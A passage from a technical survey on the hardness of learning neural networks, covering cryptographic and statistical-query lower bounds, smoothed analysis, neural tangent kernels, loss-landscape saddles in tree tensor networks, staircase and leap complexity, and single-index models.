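Chen and colleagues avoided the cheating algorithm by using networks whose outputs are often exactly equal. They start from a Boolean function f that is hard to learn on uniformly random bits and convert it into a network on Gaussian inputs, using a technique from Daniely and Vardi's 2021 paper on local pseudorandom generators.

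The signs of a Gaussian vector z are uniformly random bits, so the network could take the signs first and then compute f. But the sign function jumps at 0, and a ReLU network with weights of moderate size can only replace the jump with a steep ramp. With 1,000 inputs and ramps from −0.00001 to 0.00001, about 0.8% of inputs have a coordinate on a ramp, and on these the network would compute something meaningless. Extra units therefore detect such inputs and force the output to 0:

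output = max(0, f(ramped signs of z) − bad(z)).

Here bad(z) is large if some coordinate is on a ramp and 0 if every coordinate is well away from any ramp. Since bad(z) does not depend on the target, we can turn a Boolean example (x, f(x)) into a Gaussian one without knowing f. We give the bits of x random magnitudes to obtain z, and set the label to max(0, f(x) − bad(z)). A learner for the Gaussian problem would therefore also solve the Boolean one.

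The 2021 version yields networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output, which Chen and colleagues count as three hidden layers. Their version has one fewer layer. By applying it to parities, they prove, without any unproved assumption, that no SQ algorithm with polynomially many queries of reasonable tolerance learns all polynomial-size networks with two hidden layers on clean Gaussian data if the error must be smaller than some inverse polynomial in d.

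For other algorithms, the hardness proof uses *learning with rounding*, a variant of learning with errors (LWE). It rounds the right-hand sides of the equations to a coarser scale instead of adding random errors to them. Each label is then an exact function of the input, as noise-free data require. An efficient learner for networks with two hidden layers would solve this problem in quasi-polynomial time.

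Letting the learner choose its own inputs does not remove the hardness for deeper networks. Chen and colleagues prove that, if learning with errors (LWE) is hard, ReLU networks of some constant depth are hard to learn even when the learner can see the network's output on any input it chooses. With a single hidden layer, choosing the inputs does help, and a 2021 algorithm learns every such ReLU network efficiently.

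The hardness also extends beyond Gaussian inputs. The conversion works for most symmetric distributions with independent coordinates. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (November 2026) gave a hardness result for clean data spread uniformly over a finite grid, again with two hidden layers. The result assumes only that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

Real data rarely have independent coordinates. Many researchers believe that data such as images lie near a smooth surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) constructs surfaces on which networks with one hidden layer remain hard to learn, under a cryptographic assumption. Nearly every point on these surfaces encodes a string of random bits, so an algorithm that could learn on such a surface could also learn on random bits. The surfaces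 are as contrived as the ciphertexts, but they show that low dimension and smoothness alone do not make learning easy.

### Shaking the weights

The hard networks might be rare exceptions that become easy to learn if we change their weights slightly. Smoothed analysis tests this idea by letting an adversary choose a network and then adding Gaussian noise of size τ to every weight. The learner has to succeed only on the perturbed network, with high probability, and its running time may grow polynomially with 1/τ.

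Adding noise to the weights removes the hardness for networks with one hidden layer when the inputs are Gaussian. The noise makes the weight matrix *non-degenerate*, meaning that no hidden unit's weights are too close to a linear combination of the others'. In 2021, Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for learning all such networks, including those whose hidden units have thresholds.

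Adding another hidden layer brings the hardness back. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, prove that if local pseudorandom generators exist, networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output are hard to learn. As in the earlier proof for DNF formulas, each position in the secret seed is encoded as a string of n bits with a single 0. On Gaussian inputs, a coordinate counts as 0 if it falls below a cutoff, which happens with probability 1/n. About 37% of the time, a block of n coordinates has exactly one 0 and therefore encodes a valid position. The network outputs 0 on inputs that do not encode valid positions.

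The units that check the code act as switches. Before the perturbation, a switch that should be off receives an input of at most −1, and if the output should be 0, at least one switch receives 2 or more. If τ is a small enough inverse polynomial, the noise changes these inputs by at most 1/2, so no switch changes state. Except on a few inputs near the cutoff, the perturbed network outputs either 0 or the constant term of its output unit. Whoever runs the reduction adds the noise to that constant, so they know its value and can label the examples correctly without knowing the seed.

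So non-degenerate weight matrices do not make networks with two hidden layers easy to learn. Daniely and colleagues also prove hardness for networks with one hidden layer and a ReLU on the output when both the weights and the inputs are perturbed. The inputs there are random bits, most of them 1, with Gaussian noise added. The positive result for one hidden layer therefore depends on the inputs being Gaussian, rather than bits with Gaussian noise added. The noise in these proofs is polynomially small, and much larger perturbations might still make learning easier.

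### What algorithms can do with one hidden layer

The algorithms for Gaussian inputs look for the hidden units' directions in averages of the data. Let the target be f(x) = Σ β_i max(0, w_i·x), with unit vectors w_i and output weights β_i. The average of f(x)(xxᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix, is proportional to

Σ β_i w_i w_iᵀ.

If all the β_i are positive, the terms cannot cancel, and the large eigenvalues of this matrix reveal the space that contains the important directions. If the signs vary, the matrix may contain no information about these directions. In the hard network with eight units, which point in directions 45° apart, the terms from the four positive units exactly cancel those from the four negative ones.

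Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) used this matrix to give the first efficient algorithm for learning a small number of units with positive output weights. The problem had been open even for three units. The algorithm finds the right low-dimensional space and searches it exhaustively, so its running time is polynomial only if the number of units k is below about √(log d).

In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, gave an algorithm that is polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together. It estimates higher-degree averages and combines them with a random probe vector u to obtain the matrix

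Σ β_i |w_i·u|^(2p) w_i w_iᵀ.

Suppose |w_i·u| is 0.2 for one hidden direction and at most 0.1 for the others. With p = 10, the factor of 2 between them becomes 2²⁰, about a million. If the output weights are comparable, the matrix's leading eigenvector therefore points almost exactly along that one direction. Many probes give a list of rough candidates. The algorithm refines them in rounds, discards those that match no hidden direction, and finds the output weights by regression. With real-valued probes, the estimates would need more than polynomially many examples, but complex-valued probes keep the errors small enough.

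*Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives another polynomial-time algorithm for the same class. It also handles labels that no such network fits. Apart from ε and unavoidable label noise, the algorithm's squared error is within a factor of about k³, up to logarithmic factors, of the best network's.

When output weights can have either sign, the best algorithms are efficient only if the number of units, k, is constant. The method that Diakonikolas and colleagues give in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (2023) runs in time (dk/ε)^(O(k)). The 2020 lower bound of d^(Ω(k)) means that no correlational method can do much better. It is still open whether some other method can learn large networks of this kind from clean Gaussian data when the hidden units have no thresholds.

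Adding a little noise to the labels makes a closely related problem provably hard. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for Gaussian noise whose size shrinks polynomially with d, assuming that a continuous version of LWE is hard. The targets are again periodic functions of a hidden direction, which a network with one hidden layer can approximate if its units can have thresholds and positive or negative output weights. Noise can make the problem harder because exact labels sometimes permit algebraic attacks. Chen and colleagues cite several algorithms that use lattice reduction to solve continuous learning problems that no SQ algorithm can solve, much as Gaussian elimination learns parities.

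The table lists the main results as of December 2026. "Hard" refers to all efficient algorithms, under the assumption in brackets:

| Hidden layers | Inputs | Weights | Label noise | Status | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, convolutional, separate patches | Gaussian | any filter | none | efficient, by gradient descent | Brutzkus and Globerson, 2017 |
| One | Gaussian | non-degenerate, or slightly perturbed | none | efficient | Awasthi and colleagues, 2021 |
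| One | Gaussian | constant number of units, no thresholds | none | efficient | *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, 2023 |
| One | Gaussian | many units, positive output weights, no thresholds | none or zero-mean | efficient | Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026; Zheng, 2026 |
| One | Gaussian | many units, output weights of either sign, no thresholds | none | unknown; hard for correlational queries | Goel and colleagues, 2020; Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020 |
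| One | Gaussian | many units, output weights of either sign, thresholds | small, Gaussian | hard (continuous LWE) | *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2024 |
| One | uniform bits | arbitrary | none | hard (learning with rounding) | Chen and colleagues, 2022 |
| One, clipped output | arbitrary, may depend on the weights | random | none | hard (random K-SAT) | Daniely and Vardi, 2020 |
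| One, ReLU output | biased bits plus Gaussian noise | slightly perturbed | none | hard (local generators) | Daniely and colleagues, 2023 |
| Two | Gaussian | arbitrary | none | hard (learning with rounding); hard for all SQ algorithms without assumptions | Chen and colleagues, 2022 |
| Two, ReLU output | Gaussian | non-degenerate, or slightly perturbed | none | hard (local generators) | Daniely and colleagues, 2023 |
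| Two | uniform on a finite grid | arbitrary | none | hard (worst-case lattice problems) | *Information Loss Is All You Need*, 2026 |
| Any constant number | arbitrary, of length √d | random (Xavier) | none | efficient for any fixed error | Daniely, 2023 |

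## Do larger networks or friendlier loss surfaces remove the hardness?

Besides appealing to well-behaved inputs and weights, theorists have proposed two explanations for the success of neural networks that concern the training itself. One is that engineers train networks far larger than the task requires, which makes the data easy to fit. The other is that the loss surface, although not convex, has no bad local minima where gradient descent could get stuck.

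### Why a very wide network can fit anything

Earlier experiments showed that oversized networks train faster than small ones and can fit even random labels. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved that gradient descent finds such a fit for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random starting weights. If the layer is wide enough and no two training inputs are parallel, the squared training loss falls to zero exponentially fast.

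The proof works because no single weight in a wide network has to change much. Suppose the output is

f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_m max(0, w_m·x)],

where each a_i is +1 or −1 and stays fixed, the w_i start as random Gaussian vectors, and x has length 1. If every w_i moves by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by about m · (1/√m) · (1/√m) = 1. With 10,000 hidden units, each weight vector therefore moves by only about 0.01. For a given input, such a small shift turns at most about 1% of the units on or off, and the contributions of all the others remain linear in the weights.

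We can therefore replace the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f_θ₀(x).

The vector ∇f_θ₀(x) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights. These derivatives are features that depend on x in a complicated way but stay fixed during training, which only chooses their coefficients, θ − θ₀. A very wide network therefore behaves like a kernel method near its starting point.

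The inner product of two inputs' feature vectors,

K(x, x′) = ∇f_θ₀(x) · ∇f_θ₀(x′),

is the *neural tangent kernel*. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K converges to a fixed function and stays there throughout training. For the network above, if x and x′ form an angle φ, this function is cos φ · (π − φ)/2π.

The kernel determines how fast the training errors shrink. Let r_i = f(x_i) − y_i be the error on example i. If gradient descent on the squared loss takes very small steps, then

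dr_i/dt = −Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) r_j.

Suppose two inputs 60° apart have labels +1 and −1, and the output starts at 0. K is 1/2 for each input with itself and 1/6 for the pair, so both errors shrink like e^(−t/3), at the rate 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. If the inputs are only 1° apart, the rate is 0.0029 and fitting them takes more than 100 times as long. If they coincide, the rate is 0, because no function can give one input two different labels.

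### What such networks provably learn

A kernel method predicts well if some linear predictor with small coefficients over its features comes close to the target. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, say it needs about B²/ε² examples, where B is the length of the coefficient vector times the greatest length of a feature vector, and ε is the permitted excess error. Low-degree polynomials meet the condition for suitable kernels, since n coordinates have only about n^r products of up to r factors. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that nearly all earlier proofs that gradient descent can train a network concerned targets that are linear over fixed features.

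Some neural networks also meet the condition. Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2015), in *ℓ₁-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, consider target networks with any number of hidden units but limited weights. The inputs have length at most 1, the weights into each unit of the first hidden layer form a vector of length at most L, and the absolute weights into each later unit add up to at most L. Their algorithm never trains a network. It uses the kernel

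K(x, x′) = 1/(2 − x·x′) = 1/2 + (x·x′)/4 + (x·x′)²/8 + …,

whose features are all products of input coordinates, with longer products scaled down. A hidden unit that squares its input is linear in these features, as noted earlier, and so is a unit with any other activation function that has a suitable power series. For each further hidden layer, the algorithm applies the formula again to its own result. If x·x′ = 0.5, for instance, the kernel is 1/(2 − 0.5) = 0.67 for one hidden layer and 1/(2 − 0.67) = 0.75 for two.

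The resulting predictor's loss exceeds that of the best network in the class by at most ε, for any data distribution and any labels. The running time does not depend on the number of hidden units and is polynomial if L and the number of layers are constant. But the running time grows steeply with L. With squaring units and k hidden layers, B is at most (2L)^(2^(k+1) − 1), which is (2L)³ for one layer and (2L)⁷ for two. With one layer of smooth sigmoid-like units, the bound on B grows exponentially in L² and is about 10²⁷ for L = 3.

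Zhang, Lee and Jordan also prove that, under the cryptographic assumption of Klivans and Sherstov, no algorithm can learn networks of sigmoid-like or ReLU-like units in time polynomial in L. To imitate an intersection of halfspaces, each hidden unit has to jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between neighbouring inputs. When inputs are scaled to length 1, this requires weights that grow with the dimension. The networks that encode decryption therefore have large norms and fall outside the class of small-norm networks that are easy to learn.

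The kernel method also did fairly well in practice. Trained on 10,000 handwritten MNIST digits, it misread 3.1% of new ones, compared with 5.0% for a fully connected network with 500 hidden units and 2.1% for a convolutional network. When the digits had pictures behind them, the error rates were 22%, 29% and 9%, respectively.

### Why width cannot make the worst case easy

Adding units does not avoid the hardness theorems for improper learning, because they already allow the learner to output a network of any polynomial size. The theorems also apply to infinitely wide networks when the limiting kernel has a formula, as in the example above, because the kernel's predictor can then be computed in time polynomial in the number of examples.

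Du and colleagues' theorem still holds for hard targets, because it is only about the training set. Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on images of 169 squares, each black or white at random, labelled by parity. The network learned the training set but did no better than guessing on new images.

### Targets that networks learn and fixed kernels do not

The kernel regime cannot fully explain the successes of training either, because networks can learn some targets that no kernel method of reasonable size can learn. Daniely and Malach give one such target, in which the label is the product of k hidden bits, written as ±1. In half of the examples, all n bits are independent coin flips. In the other half, the hidden bits all have the same value, which is also the label because k is odd.

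Over the whole distribution, each hidden bit has correlation 1/2 with the label, and the other bits have none. The first step of gradient descent therefore changes the weights of the hidden bits most, and many hidden units come to depend mainly on the sum of these bits. The output layer can then combine these units into the parity, much as in the earlier formula for three bits, and finding the output weights is a convex problem. Daniely and Malach prove that gradient descent reaches a small error if k is at most of order n^(1/10) and the network is large enough.

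A linear predictor over fixed features has no such first step. Take any N features with values between −1 and 1, and allow coefficient vectors of length up to B. If k is at most n/16, then for some choice of hidden bits the average hinge loss is at least

1/2 − √N · B / (√2 · 2^k).

A predictor that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1, so the bound means that fixed features barely help on the half of the data with independent bits. With k = 50, a million features and B = 1,000, the subtracted term is less than a billionth.

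The theorem about the network gives a useful bound only when the network is enormous. One term in the error bound is k⁸/√q, where q is half the number of hidden units. Ignoring constants, even k = 3 requires q to exceed four billion before this term falls below 0.1. Experiments suggest that much smaller networks also have an advantage. Daniely and Malach trained a network with 512 hidden units to predict whether the sum of three handwritten digits, shown side by side, was odd. It reached almost 80% accuracy. They also trained a version that stayed in the kernel regime because they fixed which ReLU units were active on each input. That version barely beat chance, as did two models with random features. On single digits, all these methods performed about equally well.

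In this example, a linear predictor can still do well on the easy half of the data. Malach and colleagues ask whether gradient descent can only amplify an advantage that the tangent kernel already has. They again use a parity of k hidden bits, but change the input distribution. With probability 1 − α, all n bits are fair coin flips, and with probability α, each bit is independently +1 with probability 3/4. The label's correlation with a hidden bit is α/2^(k−1), four times its correlation with any bit outside the parity.

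Their model has one trainable weight θ_i per input bit. Near θ = 0 it behaves like the linear predictor 2θ·x, but once some weights reach 3/n, it outputs the product of the corresponding bits. One gradient step of the right size from θ = 0 moves the weights of the hidden bits to 4/n and the others to 1/n. The model then computes the parity exactly, and its squared loss falls from 1/2 to 0.

No kernel of moderate size performs nearly as well. For n = 128 and k = 7, there are about 95 billion possible subsets, and a kernel with 16,000 features cannot reduce the loss on all of them by more than α/2 plus a ten-millionth. α can be as small as one over any polynomial in n if gradient estimates are correspondingly precise. The model is artificial, since most of its weights are fixed and serve to select the bits. But Malach and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with 128 hidden ReLU units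 on the same kind of data, and it too learned the parity when α was positive.

The tangent kernel must nevertheless have some advantage if the network initially outputs 0 on every input. Suppose gradient descent succeeds even when its gradient estimates are off by up to τ. The first gradient must then have length at least τ, since otherwise 0 would be an acceptable estimate and training might never start. A short gradient step also improves the linearized model, so the tangent kernel can lower the squared loss by at least τ²/(2C²), where C bounds the size of the model's outputs and gradients.

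A network that starts with nonzero outputs can learn without this advantage. In a second example, most inputs are uniformly random, and their labels are the parity of a hidden subset of the bits. With a small probability α, the input is instead a fixed pattern, +1 on the hidden bits and −1 elsewhere, and its label is a coin flip. No single bit is correlated with the label. But if the model initially outputs −1 everywhere, the first gradient step raises its output, and each weight moves in proportion to the average value of its bit, which is α for hidden bits and −α for the others. This one step identifies the hidden subset and reduces the loss to at most α. For any polynomial-size kernel chosen in advance, there is some subset for which the kernel has only an exponentially small advantage.

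In all these examples the input distribution reveals the hidden bits, and a short program that computes a few averages could find them too. The separations show that learned features can be far better than fixed ones, but not that networks overcome the hardness of learning parities on uniform inputs. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) extends these results to larger subsets, including parities of a sixteenth of all the bits, again on structured inputs.

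### A model with hard targets and no bad minima

Theorems also support the explanation based on loss surfaces. In a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear units, every local minimum of the squared loss is global. In the kernel regime, the loss is convex. Zach Furman and colleagues argue in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (September 2026) that such models leave out what makes training hard. Deep linear networks compute only linear functions, which are easy to learn. A kernel predictor is a sum with one term per training example, so a predictor that needs too many examples is also too slow to evaluate. A small network, however, can compute parities quickly even though gradient descent cannot learn them.

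Furman and colleagues therefore study *tree tensor networks*, which can compute parities but are simple enough to analyse exactly. Such a network is a tree whose nodes hold tables of trainable weights. Each node receives vectors from the branches below it or from the input, and outputs a vector that is linear in each of them separately. The simplest such map is the product uv, which is linear in u when v is fixed and in v when u is fixed, but not in both together. If the tree is a single chain, the result is a deep linear network.

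These trees can compute logical formulas. Represent the bit 0 by the vector (1, 0) and the bit 1 by (0, 1). For vectors u = (u₀, u₁) and v = (v₀, v₁), the following maps are linear in each argument and act as logic gates:

AND(u, v) = (u₀v₀ + u₀v₁ + u₁v₀, u₁v₁)

OR(u, v) = (u₀v₀, u₀v₁ + u₁v₀ + u₁v₁)

XOR(u, v) = (u₀v₀ + u₁v₁, u₀v₁ + u₁v₀)

Consider the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), with the first three bits equal to 1 and the last equal to 0. Two lower nodes compute the ANDs, and the root combines them:

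AND((0, 1), (0, 1)) = (0, 1)

AND((0, 1), (1, 0)) = (1, 0)

OR((0, 1), (1, 0)) = (0, 1)

The output represents 1, which is correct. Each node's table has eight entries, one for each combination of two input coordinates and one output coordinate, so the whole network has 24 weights. If all three nodes hold the table for XOR, the same network computes the parity of the four bits.

A tree tensor network can compute any *read-once* formula, in which each variable appears at most once, with one node per gate. For example, the parity of 1,024 bits takes 1,023 nodes and 8,184 weights. The model can express every parity, so the statistical query bound applies to it, and gradient descent cannot learn all its targets in polynomially many steps.

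Furman and colleagues rule out bad local minima as the reason when the weights are *minimum-norm*, meaning that no other weights compute the same function with a smaller sum of squares. They prove that, for every target the tree can compute exactly, every minimum-norm local minimum of the average squared loss is a global minimum with loss 0.

A chain of two nodes with single weights a and b, which multiplies its input by ab, illustrates the condition. It could multiply by 6 using a = 1 and b = 6, whose squares add up to 37, but the minimum-norm choice is a = b = √6, whose squares add up to 12. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so weights that start equal in size stay equal in size. Likewise, in larger trees, training that starts at a minimum-norm point stays at such points. A penalty on large weights makes any initial imbalance shrink exponentially.

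The condition is necessary. Furman and colleagues construct a small tree whose target is a table with three entries equal to 1 and all others 0. At one setting of the weights, the output has only two of the three 1s, and some other weights have no effect. Any small change that starts to produce the third 1 also makes these idle weights affect the output, and the errors they cause outweigh the gain. This setting is therefore a bad local minimum, but it is not minimum-norm, because changing the idle weights to 0 leaves the output unchanged and reduces the sum of squared weights from 14 to 8.

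Even without the condition, a path that never goes uphill leads from every imperfect setting to a lower loss. The path may start out level, however, and training can stall there. Points with zero gradient that are not global minima still exist. Furman and colleagues prove that at each of them, some node uses fewer dimensions of a connection than are available, so a smaller network could compute the same function. They had AI models formalize this theorem and the one about local minima for the proof checker Lean. This exposed a gap in their argument for targets that are 0 everywhere, which they fixed.

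### The flat saddle in parity

For the parity of n bits, with n a power of two, Furman and colleagues examine the point at which every weight is 1/2. The output there is (1/2, 1/2) for every input, so the network is undecided. The gradient is zero, but the point is a saddle, because the loss falls in some directions. Within a small distance r of it, the loss can fall by at most

C · r^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C, which may depend on n. They describe this as a saddle of order at least n/2. At an ordinary saddle, the loss falls in proportion to r².

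The exponent comes from the number of nodes that have to change together. The inputs enter in pairs at n/2 nodes. If all the weights at one of these nodes are still 1/2, its output does not depend on its two bits. The network's output then does not depend on them either, and a function that does not depend on every bit is uncorrelated with the parity of all the bits. The root also has to change, because otherwise its two outputs remain equal. Any improvement is therefore a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes, one for each of these nodes.

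To see how slow the descent can be, suppose that the loss falls like s^(n/2 + 1) at distance s from the saddle, with the constant set to 1. The speed of gradient descent is then (n/2 + 1) · s^(n/2), and integrating its inverse gives the time it takes to get from s = 0.1 to s = 1:

| Input bits | Exponent | Fall in the loss at distance 0.1 | Time to reach distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary saddle) | 2 | 10⁻² | 1.2 |
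| 4 | 3 | 10⁻³ | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 67 |
| 16 | 9 | 10⁻⁹ | 160,000 |
| 32 | 17 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.9 × 10¹² |

The true exponent may be higher still. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the order of the saddle is n − 2 rather than n/2, and have checked this numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

The randomness in SGD may help somewhat. To leave a bad local minimum, the noise would have to push the weights uphill, and the expected time this takes grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. A saddle has no barrier, but random changes still have to alter all n/2 + 1 nodes in a coordinated way before the loss falls noticeably, and until then the gradient gives almost no guidance.

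Furman and colleagues offer this saddle as a plausible mechanism for a failure that the statistical query bound already guarantees. They have not proved that training from a typical starting point passes near it, or that saddles like it are the reason parities are hard to learn. Their theorem about local minima shows that a surface without bad minima can still take too long to descend. The theorem applies equally to an AND of all the inputs and to their parity, so the absence of bad minima cannot explain why some of these targets are easier to learn than others.

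## What structure in the target makes it learnable by gradient descent?

Theorists have also looked for properties of the target that help gradient descent when the training data contain only inputs and labels, because the absence of bad local minima does not explain why some targets are easier to learn than others. The best understood property is that one part of the target is easy to find, and finding it makes the next part easier to find.

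### Staircases

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of uniformly random bits, written as +1 and −1:

h₁ = x₁x₂x₃

h₂ = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The functions h₁ and h₂ each depend on three of the d input bits, and the learner does not know which three. A linear predictor over fixed features needs at least about d³ examples to learn either function. A network with one hidden layer can learn h₂ from order d examples, but it needs more than that for h₁, which is a three-bit parity.

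Gradient descent changes a weight most when the corresponding input correlates with the label. At first, the only input that correlates with h₂ is x₁, so the hidden units come to depend on x₁. Some of them are then active mainly when x₁ = +1, and on those inputs

h₂ = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃.

Now x₂ correlates with the label too, and the weights on it grow. Some units then respond mainly to inputs with x₁ = x₂ = +1, where h₂ = 2 + x₃, so the weights on x₃ can grow in the same way.

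h₁ has no such first step, because no single bit correlates with it. Even a unit active only when x₁ = +1 would not help, because the label on those inputs is x₂x₃, which is uncorrelated with both x₂ and x₃.

Every function of bits is a weighted sum of terms, each a product of some of the bits. Abbe and colleagues studied very wide networks whose hidden weights move far from their starting values, unlike those in the kernel regime. They proved that such a network can learn a target from order d examples only if the target has the merged-staircase property, meaning its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new variable. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has this property, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ introduces two variables at once. The property is also nearly sufficient. The only exceptions are special cases, such as some symmetric functions, and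 almost any change to their coefficients makes them learnable.

If the target depends on a fixed number k of bits, brute force also works in polynomial time by checking all products of up to k bits. This takes about d^k steps, and the staircase structure lowers the exponent. The advantage is larger if k grows slowly with d. Networks can then still learn full staircases from polynomially many examples, but linear predictors over fixed features cannot.

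### Leap complexity

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extend the analysis to targets that introduce several variables at once. The *leap* of a target is the largest number of new variables any one term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. For a target with leap L, they conjecture that SGD with a new example at each step needs about d^(L − 1) steps, or about d steps if L = 1.

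The exponent comes from the random starting weights, which have size about 1/√d. If the target is a product of k bits, the derivative starts at about d^(−(k−1)/2) for a relevant weight and about d^(−(k+1)/2) for an irrelevant one. With k = 4 and d = 100, these are 0.001 and 0.00001. Detecting a signal of size 0.001 in noisy data takes about 1/0.001² = 1,000,000 examples, which is d³.

The following targets all contain the parity of the same six bits. The numbers of steps ignore constants and logarithms:

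| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion |

Adding simpler terms to the target makes the parity far easier to learn. Kernel methods do not benefit, because the number of examples and features they need depends on the target's degree. For all four targets this number is about d⁶, or 10¹² for d = 100.

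Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100 input bits. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the successive leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus. The network learned the four terms after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps.

The general law is still a conjecture. It covers inputs that are uniformly random bits or Gaussian, and fully connected networks whose starting weights have the same distribution in every direction. This condition on the weights excludes networks built to imitate other algorithms. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for one class of functions on Gaussian inputs, using networks with one hidden layer and a modified form of SGD that trains the layers separately.

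Some kernel methods can also learn staircase functions step by step. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) analyses a method that fits a kernel predictor, gives more weight to the coordinates the predictor depends on most, and fits again. With slightly more than d^p examples and a constant number of rounds, the method learns every part of a sparse polynomial that can be reached in leaps of at most p. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₃x₄x₆ and p = 1, this is everything except the last term. The method works because it revises its features, which an ordinary kernel method cannot do.

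### One hidden direction

Similar results exist for Gaussian inputs when the label depends on a single hidden direction. In these *single-index models*, the label is y = σ(w*·x), where w* is an unknown unit vector.

For Gaussian inputs, the Hermite polynomials play the role that parities play for random bits. The first four are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3, and no two of them are correlated. Any reasonable σ is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials and a constant. Its *information exponent* l is the lowest degree in this sum, not counting the constant. For σ(z) = z³ − 3z, the information exponent is 3. For σ(z) = z³ it is 1, because z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z contains the first Hermite polynomial.

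The information exponent determines how slowly training starts. Let m be the cosine of the angle between a hidden unit's weight vector w and the target direction w*. In 10,000 dimensions, m is about 0.01 at a random start. If σ is the Hermite polynomial of degree l and the unit applies the same function, the unit's correlation with the label is m^l. The slope of this correlation with respect to m is l · m^(l−1), which at the random start is 1 for l = 1 but only 0.0003 for l = 3.

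Noise slows the start further. With learning rate η, the useful part of a step on one example increases m by about η · m^(l−1). The rest of the step is noise of length about η√d in other directions. This noise makes w longer, and rescaling w to length 1 then reduces m by about η²d · m. For the increase to exceed the reduction when m is about 1/√d, η has to be below about d^(−l/2). At that learning rate, m needs about d^(l−1) steps to grow noticeably.

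*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) reviews how many examples different methods need. One-pass SGD needs about d^(l−1) for l above 1. Methods limited to correlational queries (averages of y · g(x)) need about d^(l/2), and some algorithms achieve this by smoothing the loss. Brute-force search can find w* from about d examples.

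### Changing the loss or reusing the data

Gradient descent on the squared loss makes only correlational queries, but a different loss can avoid this restriction. If the network's output starts at 0, the derivative of the absolute loss |f(x) − y| initially depends only on the sign of y. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y · z is 0, but the average of sign(y) · z is about −0.44, so the first step can detect the hidden direction.

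Damian and colleagues define the *generative exponent* as the lowest information exponent achievable by applying a function to the labels. If this exponent is k, their algorithm finds w* from about d^(k/2) examples, or about d if k is 1 or 2. The algorithm transforms the labels, averages Hermite polynomials of the inputs weighted by the transformed labels, extracts a rough estimate of w* from these averages, and refines it in a few rounds. They also prove that neither efficient statistical query algorithms nor tests based on low-degree polynomials can do better.

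The table gives the approximate number of examples for d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| σ(z) | Information exponent | One-pass SGD | Best method using averages of y · g(x) | Generative exponent | Best statistical query method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 1 | 10⁴ |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 1 | 10⁴ |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 2 | 10⁴ |
| z² · e^(−z²) | 4 | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 4 | 10⁸ |

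Every polynomial σ has a generative exponent of 1 or 2, and the exponent is 2 only if σ is even (σ(−z) = σ(z)). So if the learner may transform the labels, high-degree Hermite polynomials are no harder to learn than low-degree ones.

No transformation of the label helps with the last function in the table. The function is even, so the label gives no information about the sign of z. Nor does knowing the label change the average of z², which is exactly 1 for every label and also 1 over all inputs. Almost every label comes from two possible values of z², one below 1 and one above it, and their probability-weighted average is 1. For example, the label 0.2 comes from z² = 0.26 about 68% of the time and from z² = 2.54 about 32% of the time.

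Damian and colleagues construct smooth functions with arbitrarily large generative exponents, so the smoothness of σ does not guarantee easy learning. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that some noisy models with a generative exponent of only 2 also need far more data for efficient learning than for brute force.

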